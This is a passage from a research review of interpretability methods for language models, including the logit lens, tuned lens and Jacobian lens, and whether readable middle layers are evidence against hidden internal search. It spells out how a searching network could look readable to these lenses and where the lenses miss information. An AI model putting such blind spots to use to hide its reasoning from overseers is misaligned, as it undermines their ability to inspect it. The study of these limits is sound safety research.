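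Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, gives another reason not to equate smooth change with simple computation. Yoo split each layer's update into a part that a restricted function of the same token's state can reproduce and a remainder. The reproducible part has almost the same direction as the full update, but the computation that matters for the model's function is concentrated in the remainder, which points in a different direction. A graph of the states could therefore look smooth because the reproducible part dominates it.

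If layers are interchangeable refinement steps, running some of them again should help. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried this without retraining in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*. On a test of pronoun resolution, every range of layers they repeated in Gemma 2 2B made the model worse. When they averaged the repeated states with the original ones, accuracy rose from 68.75 to 69.53 percent, a gain smaller than the uncertainty of about 1.3 points. They had also chosen which layers to repeat using that same test. Gains for the Gemma models on most other tests were similarly small, and results for Llama 3 8B were mixed. Lys and colleagues regard this as support for refinement, but the support is weak because the repetition had to stay close to the normal states to avoid doing harm.

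Refinement and optimisation can also be the same process. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews work on transformers that fit a regression from examples in the prompt. This work includes a proof that stacked attention layers can each carry out one step of gradient descent, so that L layers approximate L steps. Such a network would converge smoothly while reducing an explicit error. It comes close to being an optimiser under the broader definition from Hubinger and colleagues, but it does not meet the narrower definition of search because it improves one solution without comparing it with others.

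### A deep network as many short paths

The forum's lookup-table picture, in which shallow patterns write their predictions straight into the residual stream, drew on a different theory of residual networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expanded the layer equation. For two layers it becomes

h_2 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0))

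Information can pass through each layer or skip it, which makes four paths here and 2^n paths in a network with n layers. Most paths have a middling length. In an image network with 54 blocks, more than 95 percent of them pass through between 19 and 35 blocks. But the training signal fades along long paths, and nearly all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45 percent of the total. Veit and colleagues then trained a fresh network with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active at each step, to match the lengths of these effective paths. Its error was 5.96 percent, against 6.10 percent for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained networks also tolerated the removal and reordering of blocks. (Later researchers removed layers from language models too.)

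These results make a large collection of shallow patterns more plausible, but they leave room for search. The paths can interact because F_2 receives the sum h_0 + F_1(h_0), and a nonlinear function of a sum generally differs from the sum of the function's values on each term. For example, a neuron that responds only when its input exceeds 1.5 does not respond to an input of 1 from either source alone, but does respond when both arrive together. Comparing two scores needs this kind of interaction. A path of 17 blocks is short compared with 54, but it could still allow several rounds of search. If a round of proposing and scoring took four layers, 17 layers would be enough for four rounds.

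Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, thought that the ensemble view did not explain how a layer can work when removing others changes its input. They proposed that successive blocks estimate the same features, so that removing a block leaves a rougher estimate in the same format. In a 50-layer image network, the average difference between a block's estimate and the final value was indeed close to zero in the first three of four stages, and the spread of that difference shrank from block to block. The level of representation changes between stages, where a projection alters the size of the state. A transformer has no such projection between its embedding and its output, so the theory, applied strictly, implies a single level of representation from the current word to the next one. That is hard to believe, so theories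 developed for image classifiers evidently transfer only in part to language models.

### Linear at one input

The logit lens applies the same matrix to every input, but the network's own computation is not linear in this way. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) showed that for any one input sequence, a set of matrices specific to that sequence can reproduce the output of models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with a relative error of about one in a million.

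The method freezes the nonlinear parts at the values they take on that input. For example, the function Swish, which some of these models use, multiplies a number x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2 the factor is 0.88, so the frozen function is 0.88x. This gives the correct value of 1.76 at x = 2, but at x = −2 it gives −1.76 instead of −0.24. Golden freezes the attention weights and the normalisation in the same way, and states explicitly that the matrices fail even near the input and must be recomputed for every sequence.

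Choosing the best of several options is linear in this sense too. Multiplying the scores 3, 5 and 4 by the row (0, 1, 0) gives 5, the largest. If the first score rises to 6, the right row is (1, 0, 0). Each choice is a linear operation once the winner is known, but all the comparison happens in finding the row. A network that searches would therefore pass Golden's test as easily as one that does not. The matrices remain useful for identifying which input words contributed to an answer.

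### A searching network that looks readable

In the road map example from the first section, a network must choose between roads A, B and C. Its first layer works out where road A leads and gives it a score of 3 for how well it serves the journey. The second layer does the same for B, which scores 5, and the third for C, which scores 4. Each layer then compares its new score with the best so far and updates the output directions to point to the current best road. An MLP can make this comparison because the larger of a and b is a + max(0, b − a).

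| After layer | Road evaluated | Score | Best so far | Lens reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | A | A |
| 2 | B | 5 | B | B |
| 3 | C | 4 | B | B |

The network generates alternatives, works out their consequences, scores them and selects one, so it searches by the definition used here. The logit lens shows a reasonable first guess, a correction and then a stable prediction. The scores occupy other coordinates of the hidden state, to which the unembedding matrix gives tiny weights. The weights are not exactly zero because the matrix would then lack full column rank. The full list of logits therefore still contains the scores, but they do not affect the top token.

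A network that relies on memory could produce the same readings, so the lens cannot distinguish it from a network that searches. The memory-based network might start with A because A is the most common answer in its training data, then recognise the map in the second layer and replace A with B.

A small change to the searching network makes its lens distributions converge more gradually, as people see in language models. Each layer now writes the score of the road it evaluates directly as that road's logit, with zero for roads not yet evaluated. The readings are still A, B and B, but the KL divergence from the final distribution falls from 1.99 nats to 0.70 and then to zero. Alternatively, the network could keep all three scores out of the output directions until the last layer, and the lens would show nothing useful before then. The readings therefore depend on when the network writes its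 provisional choice into those directions, and they don't establish whether it searched.

### A network that looks unreadable and does not search

Adding a rotation to the three-token network gives the opposite case, in which the lens output looks like search but no search takes place. Suppose an early layer has looked up the answer B, and each of the next three layers rotates the state anticlockwise by 90 degrees. The state passes through (−2, 0), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which the lens decodes as C, C, A and finally B. An observer might think the network was trying one answer after another, but it looked up only B and then rotated the state that encodes it.

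A fixed matrix for each layer would undo the rotation and reveal B from the start, so the network is unreadable only through the logit lens. Trained networks are unlikely to rotate this much, for the reasons given above. But the example shows that nonsensical logit lens readings in the middle layers are not by themselves evidence of search. Together with the road network, it rules out a strict implication between readability and search in either direction.

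### What depth limits

The road network needs one layer per road. If every search had to work that way, a 48-layer network could compare at most 48 options, which would be a severe limit. According to *interpreting GPT*, a network has to produce the next token by its last layer, so the more layers it uses for anything else, the fewer remain for the conversion.

The limit applies only to steps that depend on each other. Once the network has scored the roads in parallel at their own token positions, an attention head at the final position can select the highest-scoring one in a single layer. Attention converts scores into weights with softmax, so the scores 3, 5 and 4 give B a weight of 0.67. If the head first multiplies the scores by ten, B gets more than 0.9999. The same operation works for a thousand roads if the best one is clearly ahead. Comparing them in pairs would take ten rounds, since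 2^10 is 1,024.

Tracing a long route can take fewer layers than the route has junctions. From a list of where each road leads, a network can in principle compute where every two-road route leads, then every four-road route, then every eight-road route. Six rounds would cover routes of 64 roads. This takes more space, because each round has to store results for every starting point. In a game with 30 legal moves each turn, comparing the immediate moves in parallel requires room for only 30 results, but scoring every three-move sequence at once would require room for 27,000.

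Some image networks trade depth for width. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives each block several parallel functions. A 14-layer version with ten functions per block had a 6.42 percent error rate on small colour images, compared with 6.61 percent for a standard 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. Classifying images may not need search, so the comparison shows only that a shallow network can sometimes replace a deep one.

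A transformer's fixed depth rules out a long search in which each evaluation determines what to examine next. A chess program searches this way when it examines a reply, finds a threat and changes its plan. A fixed network cannot do this thousands of times in one forward pass, however wide it is. The depth limit therefore makes general-purpose search hard, but it still allows a brief comparison of a few options, and even that modest search could undermine the broad conclusion against internal search.

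### An illustrative update

Readable layers can still be evidence against search if they are less common in networks that search than in networks that don't. Architecture and training push searching networks towards readability too, and the road network's provisional answer can stay readable at no disadvantage. But some searches would not make their results readable until a comparison was finished, and networks that run them would look less smooth.

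The previous section's invented figures gave readable layers a probability of 0.6 in a network that searches and 0.9 in one that does not. Starting from even odds, and taking "readable" to mean smooth convergence, the calculation is

P(search | smooth) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4

The evidence multiplies the odds of search by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, whatever they were before. Someone who started at 80 percent would end at about 73 percent, and someone who started at 10 would end at about 7. Multiplying by two thirds again for every readable layer would overstate the evidence, because the layers share one residual stream and one training process, so a second smooth layer adds little to the first. Over 48 layers, this repeated multiplication would reduce even odds to less than one in a hundred million. The 0.6 cannot be derived by algebra. Estimating it would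 require a set of networks known to search and a count of how many of them the lens can read.

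## Reading middle layers with the model's own output step

The argument against search depends on middle layers giving sensible predictions, and researchers have checked whether they do in many language models since 2020. The pattern holds well in GPT-2. In some later models it holds for roughly the second half of the layers, and in a few others it hardly holds at all.

### GPT-2 on a text it had not seen

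The main example in *interpreting GPT* is a passage from the abstract of the 2020 GPT-3 paper, which came out too late to be in GPT-2's training data. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers gave "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor") before later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "GPT-3, an", the lens gave "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", it gave "million", where the abstract has "billion". Later layers replaced "million" with a comma, a worse final answer because it isn't a number word.

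The post describes a common progression in which very early layers often give nonsense, later ones give words of the right part of speech or register, and still later ones give better guesses. At some positions, one of these stages is missing. By the middle of the network, the model's final top token usually ranks near the top already. The KL divergence from the final distribution falls gradually and is often small long before the last layer.

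The plots are only illustrations, covering twenty consecutive tokens of the abstract and a few other texts. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) later remarked in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the post gave no quantitative evidence for the refinement it described.

Some predictions emerge late instead of converging gradually. In the text that repeats "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks low until the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the model could get the answer by simply continuing the repetition. In a text that loops, the pattern likewise appears in the lens only in the upper half of the network, even after several rounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes both gradual and late convergence. When a twelve-layer model reads A B C A B, the token C may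 enter the top 20 at layer 6 and climb from there, but with more complex patterns the distribution can stay flat until the last few layers.

An answer that appears suddenly in the last layers is poor evidence of a hidden search, because a copied word can also appear that late, and copying needs no search.

### What happens to the input token

At first, nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token almost immediately, because the state after one layer already resembled the final output more than the input.

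The addendum written after Gurkenglas's objection about KL divergence weakened this conclusion. The divergence measured from the output went well above 30, the top of the colour scale, while the divergence measured from the input stayed below 30. The input token also kept a fairly high rank in many later layers, in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. "Discarded" was therefore too strong, since even a rank of 1,000 is within the top 2 percent.

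How much of the input survives depends on the context. Three commas in the same passage had very different ranks in later layers. The first "plasma" in the copying example stayed unusually visible at its own position, which suggested that early layers might preserve rare tokens for later use. But the pieces "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract were not well preserved, even though the passage had not mentioned GPT before. A reader of the post offered a simpler explanation for the initial jump. A prediction from the embedding can use only one word, whereas the first layer can draw on hundreds of words of context, so we should expect a large change there.

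In the comments, nostalgebraist suggested how a state might hold information that the lens doesn't show in a readable form. In any given context most tokens are practically impossible, so a network has little need to track them accurately. It could use their directions as working space in the middle layers and subtract the contents before the output. The lens would then give high scores to absurd words, and some of the nonsense it shows in early and middle layers would be traces of computation rather than noise. No one in the thread tested this.

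### Models the lens reads badly

The logit lens extracts little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from 2021, even though GPT-Neo has a broadly similar design to GPT-2 and the same training task. Belrose and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, and found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They had made the task easier by keeping the network's last layer in the lens, a variant that nostalgebraist devised in 2021 because the plain lens failed on these models.

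The lens fails in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and on the smallest version of Meta's OPT from the same year. In more than half of their layers, the top token is often the input token instead of a plausible continuation. GPT-2's states, by contrast, rarely look like the input after the first layer. A token on the plot may therefore be a prediction or a copy of the input, depending on the model.

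Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens is systematically biased. They averaged the lens's distributions over a whole dataset and compared the result with the average of the model's final distributions. The two averages would match if the lens were an unbiased reading of a developing prediction, but in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B they diverged by 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens the model tends to predict about a sixteenth of the probability that the final output gives them, on a geometric average. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

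This bias matters for any account of the layers as steps in a chain of reasoning. A rational forecaster's estimates should not drift in a direction that an observer can predict, or the observer could make money by betting against them. The lens's readings of GPT-Neo do drift in this way, so they are not a record of a belief that changes as evidence comes in.

GPT-Neo and GPT-2 probably differ in how they arrange their hidden states rather than in whether they search, since a linear map fitted to each layer recovers plausible predictions from GPT-Neo as well. Unreadable layers are therefore weak evidence for search. With the invented figures used earlier, 60 percent of searching networks and 90 percent of others have readable layers, so finding unreadable ones would multiply the odds of search by 0.4/0.1, or four. Now suppose that a fifth of networks of either kind would be unreadable for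 reasons unrelated to search. The shares of readable networks fall to 48 and 72 percent, and unreadable layers multiply the odds by only 0.52/0.28, or about 1.9. Readable layers still multiply the odds by 0.48/0.72, or two thirds, as before.

### Early guesses that later layers replace

Gupta and colleagues measured early guesses by cutting Wikipedia passages off at random points, giving them to four models from 2019 to 2024 (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B), and recording the top token at every layer. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, about 80 percent of those early guesses had changed. When the first layer's top token was outside the thousand most frequent, the final prediction almost always differed.

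The researchers got these results with the tuned lens, which adds a trained map before the output step. With the plain logit lens, by contrast, rare tokens outnumbered frequent ones in the early layers. Tens of thousands of tokens lie outside the thousand most frequent, so a reading that had little to do with the state's content would usually be one of them. Gupta and colleagues therefore attributed the result to the logit lens failing to decode early layers, so an odd word from an early layer may not be a guess by the model.

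A trained lens has a different weakness. If an early state held no information about the next word, a lens trained to match the final output would learn to give the average distribution, with common words on top. To check for this, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens after cutting the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. The word was still the second most common top token in early layers, and they conclude that the frequent words reflect what the states contain. Even so, "the" is a default that suits almost any sentence, and the model can replace it once attention has brought in more context, without comparing it with anything.

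The results on multiple-choice questions look more like search. The researchers gave the models four worked examples, followed by either an exam question with options A to D or a review to label as positive or negative. The valid options rose to the top ranks within about the first half of the layers, then changed order in the remaining layers. For exam questions, Pythia's top option kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. For reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe this as collecting the options and then reasoning between them.

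An intervention supports the division into two phases. The researchers copied a hidden state from a review question into the same layer of a run on an exam question. Pythia still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it after the transition. So by then the state carries the set of possible answers, and the model's output depends on it. In Llama 3 8B, however, the lens placed the transition at the wrong depth, partly because "neutral" stayed among its top tokens although it was not an option.

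Of the direct readings, this comes closest to showing alternatives and a choice between them. But the prompt supplied the alternatives, and four examples were enough to indicate which tokens could follow. The order could change because the network scores A, B, C and D by working out what each would imply, or because it recognises the question and associations between the question and one letter arrive at different layers. Either process would produce the same plot.

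Harder predictions tend to emerge later. In Pythia 6.9B, words such as "the" and "of" first reached the top rank at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. For factual questions whose answers had three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at around 20 and the third at around 12. One-token answers emerged at around layer 15. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token may take longer because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer, which would be a form of look-ahead. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because facts with longer answers may be less familiar, and when the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones.

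### A detour through English

Even when the middle layers give a sensible word, it may be in the wrong language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 and trained on text that was almost 90 percent English. Each prompt had one obvious next word, which was a translation of a word, a repetition of it, or the answer to a fill-in-the-blank sentence. For the clearest comparison, they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the lens gives the probability of both versions directly. They also tested 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

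In one prompt, four translated word pairs precede the French word "fleur", and the model has to give its Chinese translation, "花". The last layer does so, but many of the middle layers give the English word "flower".

The largest model has 80 layers, and its readings on the translation task fall into three phases. In layers 1 to 40, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent has noticeable probability. The distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, is about 14 bits. With 32,000 tokens the maximum is about 15, so the lens is close to giving every token the same probability. In layers 41 to 70, the entropy drops to 1 or 2 bits and the English word is more probable than the Chinese one. In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word becomes more probable. The smaller models, with 32 and 40 layers, follow the same pattern on translation and on the fill-in-the-blank task. On the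 repetition task, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rise together.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that a middle state represents a concept, rather than an English answer that the model then translates. In their view, the English word comes out first because training on mostly English text has placed the English rows of the unembedding matrix closest to that concept. They base this on the geometry of the states, measuring how strongly each state aligns with the matrix's rows compared with how strongly the rows align with each other. The figure was only around 20 percent until about layer 70 and then rose to 30 percent, so most of a middle state points in directions that have little to do with the next token.

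If they are right, "flower" was the vocabulary's nearest label for something that is not a word, rather than a candidate the network considered and rejected. A change in the top token from one layer to the next would then not be evidence that the network had compared two options. The change also doesn't quite match the refinement that the argument against search relies on, since the probability of the right answer stays near zero for half the network and rises steeply only in the last few layers.

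The mismatch between middle states and the output step also made the finding possible. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would have mapped the English-looking states straight to the Chinese answer and removed the effect they were looking for. They stress that later layers can use parts of a state that the plain lens does not show.

A similar intermediate step appears when models convert words between writing systems. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite words in another script without translating them. When Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" to Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the lens shows the Latin-letter pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters. The researchers also measured the share of generation steps at which the top token was a Latin-letter piece with a probability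 above 0.1. Across 130 words and five target scripts, this happened regularly in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and other models behaved similarly.

The researchers also looked for the components that select the script. In Llama-3.1-8B, overwriting the outputs of five late attention heads with values from a Hindi prompt in Devanagari switched the answer from Latin letters to Devanagari. This worked in 36 percent of cases when they intervened only on the first token, and in every case when they continued on later tokens. No comparably small group of heads produced Latin script, which seems to depend on many weak contributions across the model.

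In the 2023 forum exchange, one side held that something must translate an internal simulation into words, and the other saw no need for a substantial translator. These two studies show that the last layers do convert concepts into words or one script into another. But for the choice of script, at least, the mechanism resembles a switch and shows no sign of search.

The tokenizer also affects what the lens can display. Gurgurov and colleagues illustrate the detour with the older Llama-2 because its vocabulary has whole Devanagari characters. Llama-3 splits these characters into byte-level pieces, so the lens shows fragments that are hard to interpret, whatever the hidden states contain.

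### A network that reuses its layers

Huginn-3.5B, a 2025 model, runs the same four blocks of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Two blocks prepare the input, the four recurrent blocks (R1 to R4) process it as many times as the user chooses, and two closing blocks, the coda, prepare the output. With 16 passes, a token goes through 2 + 64 + 2 = 68 blocks. Repeating the same learned operation gives such a network more room for internal step-by-step work than an ordinary one of its size.

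In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden step-by-step reasoning. They started from almost the same premise as the forum commenter, writing that an initial guess followed by smooth refinement would be "strong evidence against" it. They gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) * 2, told it to answer immediately, and tracked the rank of its final answer through all 68 blocks, averaged over 100 questions.

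The answer's rank swung up and down by large factors in every pass. With the logit lens, the answer ranked high after most blocks and very low after each R4. The researchers then tried a second lens, which sends a state through the two coda blocks before the output step, and the pattern reversed. The table gives some of the top tokens from a single example.

| Hidden state after | Logit lens | Coda blocks, then output step |
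|---|---|---|
| R1 | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "clarification" |
| R4 | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "7" |

Both readings in each row come from the same hidden state. After R4 the logit lens gives meaningless words, but the state clearly contains numbers. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output has to serve as input to both the next pass and the coda. The sharp breaks would then reflect how the blocks connect rather than steps of reasoning.

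The researchers reasoned that the lack of smooth refinement left hidden steps possible, so they looked for them directly. In 2 * 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should arrive at 6 before 7. For 67 problems that Huginn solved correctly, they tracked the ranks of the intermediate and final answers, using only the blocks that each lens reads well. Both ranks improved quickly in the first few passes, and the final answer was generally ahead. Around the sixth pass the two changed places in most examples, which might mean that the model re-evaluates its answer, but the researchers did not pursue this. More passes also helped little. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with four passes to 4.9 percent with 32, compared with at least 24.9 percent when the model wrote out its reasoning.

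Lu and colleagues find little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning, but they don't rule it out. Huginn answered only 19 percent of the arithmetic questions correctly, so a stronger model might well behave differently. The result does clearly show that the lens can miss information, because layers alternate between readable and unreadable within a single forward pass, and the unreadable ones contain the relevant numbers.

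### Answers that lose ground near the end

In the GPT-2 plots, the leading guess mostly gains probability towards the final layers. Sometimes a word's probability rises and then falls. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) followed the probability of a word through a 28-layer model that had been instructed not to use it. The lens gave the word almost no probability in layers 0 to 21, after which the probability rose. On prompts where the model avoided the word, the probability peaked at around layer 25 and then fell, but it kept rising on prompts where the model used the word. Without the instruction, the probability rose almost identically for both groups of prompts.

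The word could appear and then disappear without a search, although we would also expect this pattern if a search had proposed the word, tested it and rejected it. The prompt contains both the word and the instruction not to use it, so one component could raise the word's score because it fits the sentence while another lowers it because of the instruction, without either working out any consequences.

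Letter counting is a more detailed example. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families how many times a given letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3. The models scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word.

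The hidden states nevertheless contained information about the count. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each layer to recover the count from the hidden state, and tested it on words it had not seen. At the word's last token, accuracy was above 80 percent in most layers of all the models, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and was consistently below 80 percent there in Qwen2.5-3B, so some of the information is evidently lost between the two positions.

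Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened mainly in the last two layers. The MLP in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer about 9, and the last MLP about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. They conclude that these components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed, and that correct and incorrect hypotheses compete during the forward pass.

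The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the count is encoded. The lens results cover only questions that the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive by the last layer. The gap also widens whenever "1" gains probability, even if the logit of the correct answer stays the same, so a late bias towards "1" would look much like active suppression. When the researchers copied activations from one run into another, they found a late attention head in Qwen that consistently worked against the correct answer, which supports the suppression account for that head at least. The competition they describe is not search in the sense used here, because nothing in the results suggests that the model evaluates "1", "2" and "3" by their consequences.

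### From a readable word to a claim about search

The sensible readings from GPT-2 reflect a real alignment between its middle states and the output step, but later layers don't necessarily use that alignment. The logit lens would show "flower" whether it was a step on the way to "花" or a by-product of a concept that happens to lie near an English word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the logit lens in general as correlational, not causal. Testing whether the English component matters requires changing it and seeing whether the Chinese answer changes.

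Failing to find something with the lens is also weak evidence that it is absent. In the counting study, trained classifiers recovered the right number from models whose output was usually wrong, and in Huginn a different decoder produced numbers where the logit lens produced "friendships".

The first premise of the argument against search is too broad. Some networks have readable states long before the last layer, but in others the states become readable late or only intermittently. Llama-2-70B has 40 layers in which the lens gives almost every token a similar probability, and the model could compare alternatives in those layers without the lens showing it.

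## Fitting a linear map from each layer to the output

When the logit lens gives nonsense, the hidden state may still hold a prediction in coordinates that the output step does not expect. Researchers test this by inserting a linear map between the two. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

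Here A_ℓ is a square matrix and b_ℓ is a vector. Each layer has its own pair, which stays the same for every input. The logit lens is the special case in which A_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and b_ℓ is zero.

The forum argument against search relied on the claim that hidden states are one linear transformation away from predictions. If A_ℓ can be chosen freely, that claim holds for more models but becomes harder to interpret. A map that predicts the output well may reflect what the hidden state already contains or what the later layers usually go on to compute. Which it reflects depends largely on how the map is chosen.

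### Regression onto the final state

The simplest choice is linear regression, which Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) used in *Jump to Conclusions*. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through the 48-layer GPT-2 and recorded the hidden states at one random position in each sentence. For every layer they then found the matrix that minimises

Σ ‖A_ℓ · h_ℓ − h_L‖², summed over the sentences

The method fits a linear map from each layer by minimizing the squared distance between the mapped state and the true final state. It uses no constant vector, and the fitting does not involve the unembedding matrix.

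On 3,000 other sentences, the top token from the early layers matched the model's top token in 28 to 45 percent of cases. Up to layer 44, the matrices beat the logit lens on this measure by more than 20 percentage points. The early layers' top token was among the model's ten most probable tokens in 62 to 82 percent of cases, but a lens that always gave "the" or a comma would often pass this test too. Yom Din and colleagues compared their matrices only with the logit lens, not with a constant guess. The 28 to 45 percent result is more informative, since no single token is likely to be the model's first choice that often.

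The gain was larger for BERT, a 2018 model that fills in masked words. BERT normalises the running total after each addition, which suits the logit lens badly, and in its first ten layers the unmapped states almost never gave the right word. The fitted matrices made more than a quarter of the final predictions readable from layer 3 onwards. The researchers also checked by hand whether the top five words were grammatical in the sentence. Across 50 sentences and all layers, 85.4 percent of the words were grammatical with the matrices, compared with 52.8 percent without them.

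The matrices capture something general about the network, because they still worked on a different kind of text. When the researchers fitted them to news and tested them on Wikipedia, or the other way round, GPT-2's rate of matches fell by only 5.5 to 8 percent on average.

Yom Din and colleagues also replaced the attention step in a run of layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 with a fitted matrix applied to each token position separately. This did less harm than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation in the same way. They speculate that attention often finishes gathering context in the early layers and that late attention matters only in more delicate cases. A search that assessed several options at different positions would need attention to combine the assessments. If late attention is mostly dispensable on ordinary text, such a search happens either early or rarely.

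Squared error has the drawback of counting every coordinate of the final state equally, whether or not the coordinate affects the prediction. An error of 10 in one very large coordinate adds as much to the total as errors of 1 in a hundred others, even if those hundred determine the next token. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) still uses squared error but forces the map through a bottleneck of 1 percent of the state's width. For the largest GPT-2, the bottleneck holds 16 numbers instead of 1,600, and the map has about a fiftieth of the parameters of a full linear map.

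### Training the map on the final distribution

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues measures error at the output instead. For each layer, training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average of

KL(final distribution ‖ lens distribution)

An error in the hidden state now affects the fit only if it changes the predicted probabilities. Each part of the map corrects a different fault of the logit lens. If the later layers of the three-token network added (0.5, 1.8) on every input, setting b_ℓ to that vector would make the lens exact. The matrix A_ℓ handles changes of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues saw such changes in Pythia 12B, where the pattern of correlations between coordinates drifted steadily from layer to layer. Two coordinates with very large variance also appeared at layer 4 and dominated the pattern from then on.

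Training starts from the logit lens, with A_ℓ set to the identity matrix, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution rather than the next word in the text, so training does not reward it for predicting text better than the model does. The lens also keeps the model's unembedding matrix. For the largest GPT-2, a new output matrix would need about 80 million entries per layer, compared with 2.6 million for A_ℓ.

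Belrose and colleagues evaluated the lens mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability of the true next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a uniform choice among ten tokens. In the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell with each successive layer. In GPT-Neo, it was also much less biased toward certain tokens than the logit lens. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made by training LLaMA further. On one test set, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than a lens trained on Vicuna, and on another the researchers found no significant difference.

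A lens can predict the output from features that the network doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens and the network depend on the same directions in the hidden state. They first found the direction whose removal changes the lens's distribution most, where removal means replacing the state's component along that direction with its average over a dataset. They then found the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and continued the forward pass.

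At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the ranking of directions by influence on the lens closely matched their ranking by influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens and a weak one on the model. In a smaller Pythia model, the researchers also replaced the activations along the ten most important directions with those from another text. This tended to shift the lens's distribution and the model's in similar ways, more so in later layers. The tuned lens matched the model's shifts somewhat better than the logit lens did throughout.

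The tuned lens therefore seems to read features that the model does use. But the model also uses directions that the lens barely reads, since even these changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. In a network that searched, the scores of rejected options could lie along such directions, because they would matter to later layers but be nearly useless for predicting the next token from the current state.

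### Averaging the effect of small changes

The Jacobian lens asks what would happen if the hidden state were slightly different. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of a final state per unit of change in one coordinate of an earlier state, when everything else at the earlier layer stays fixed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic define

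J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text like the model's training data. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps what a change in the state tends to do. The lens is not fitted to the model's predictions and has no constant term. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's main test model, the researchers took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's states because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

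At a single position, the final state is h_ℓ plus what the later layers add, so its derivative with respect to h_ℓ is the identity matrix plus the derivative of those additions. If the additions did not respond to small changes in h_ℓ, J_ℓ would be the identity and the Jacobian lens would reduce to the logit lens.

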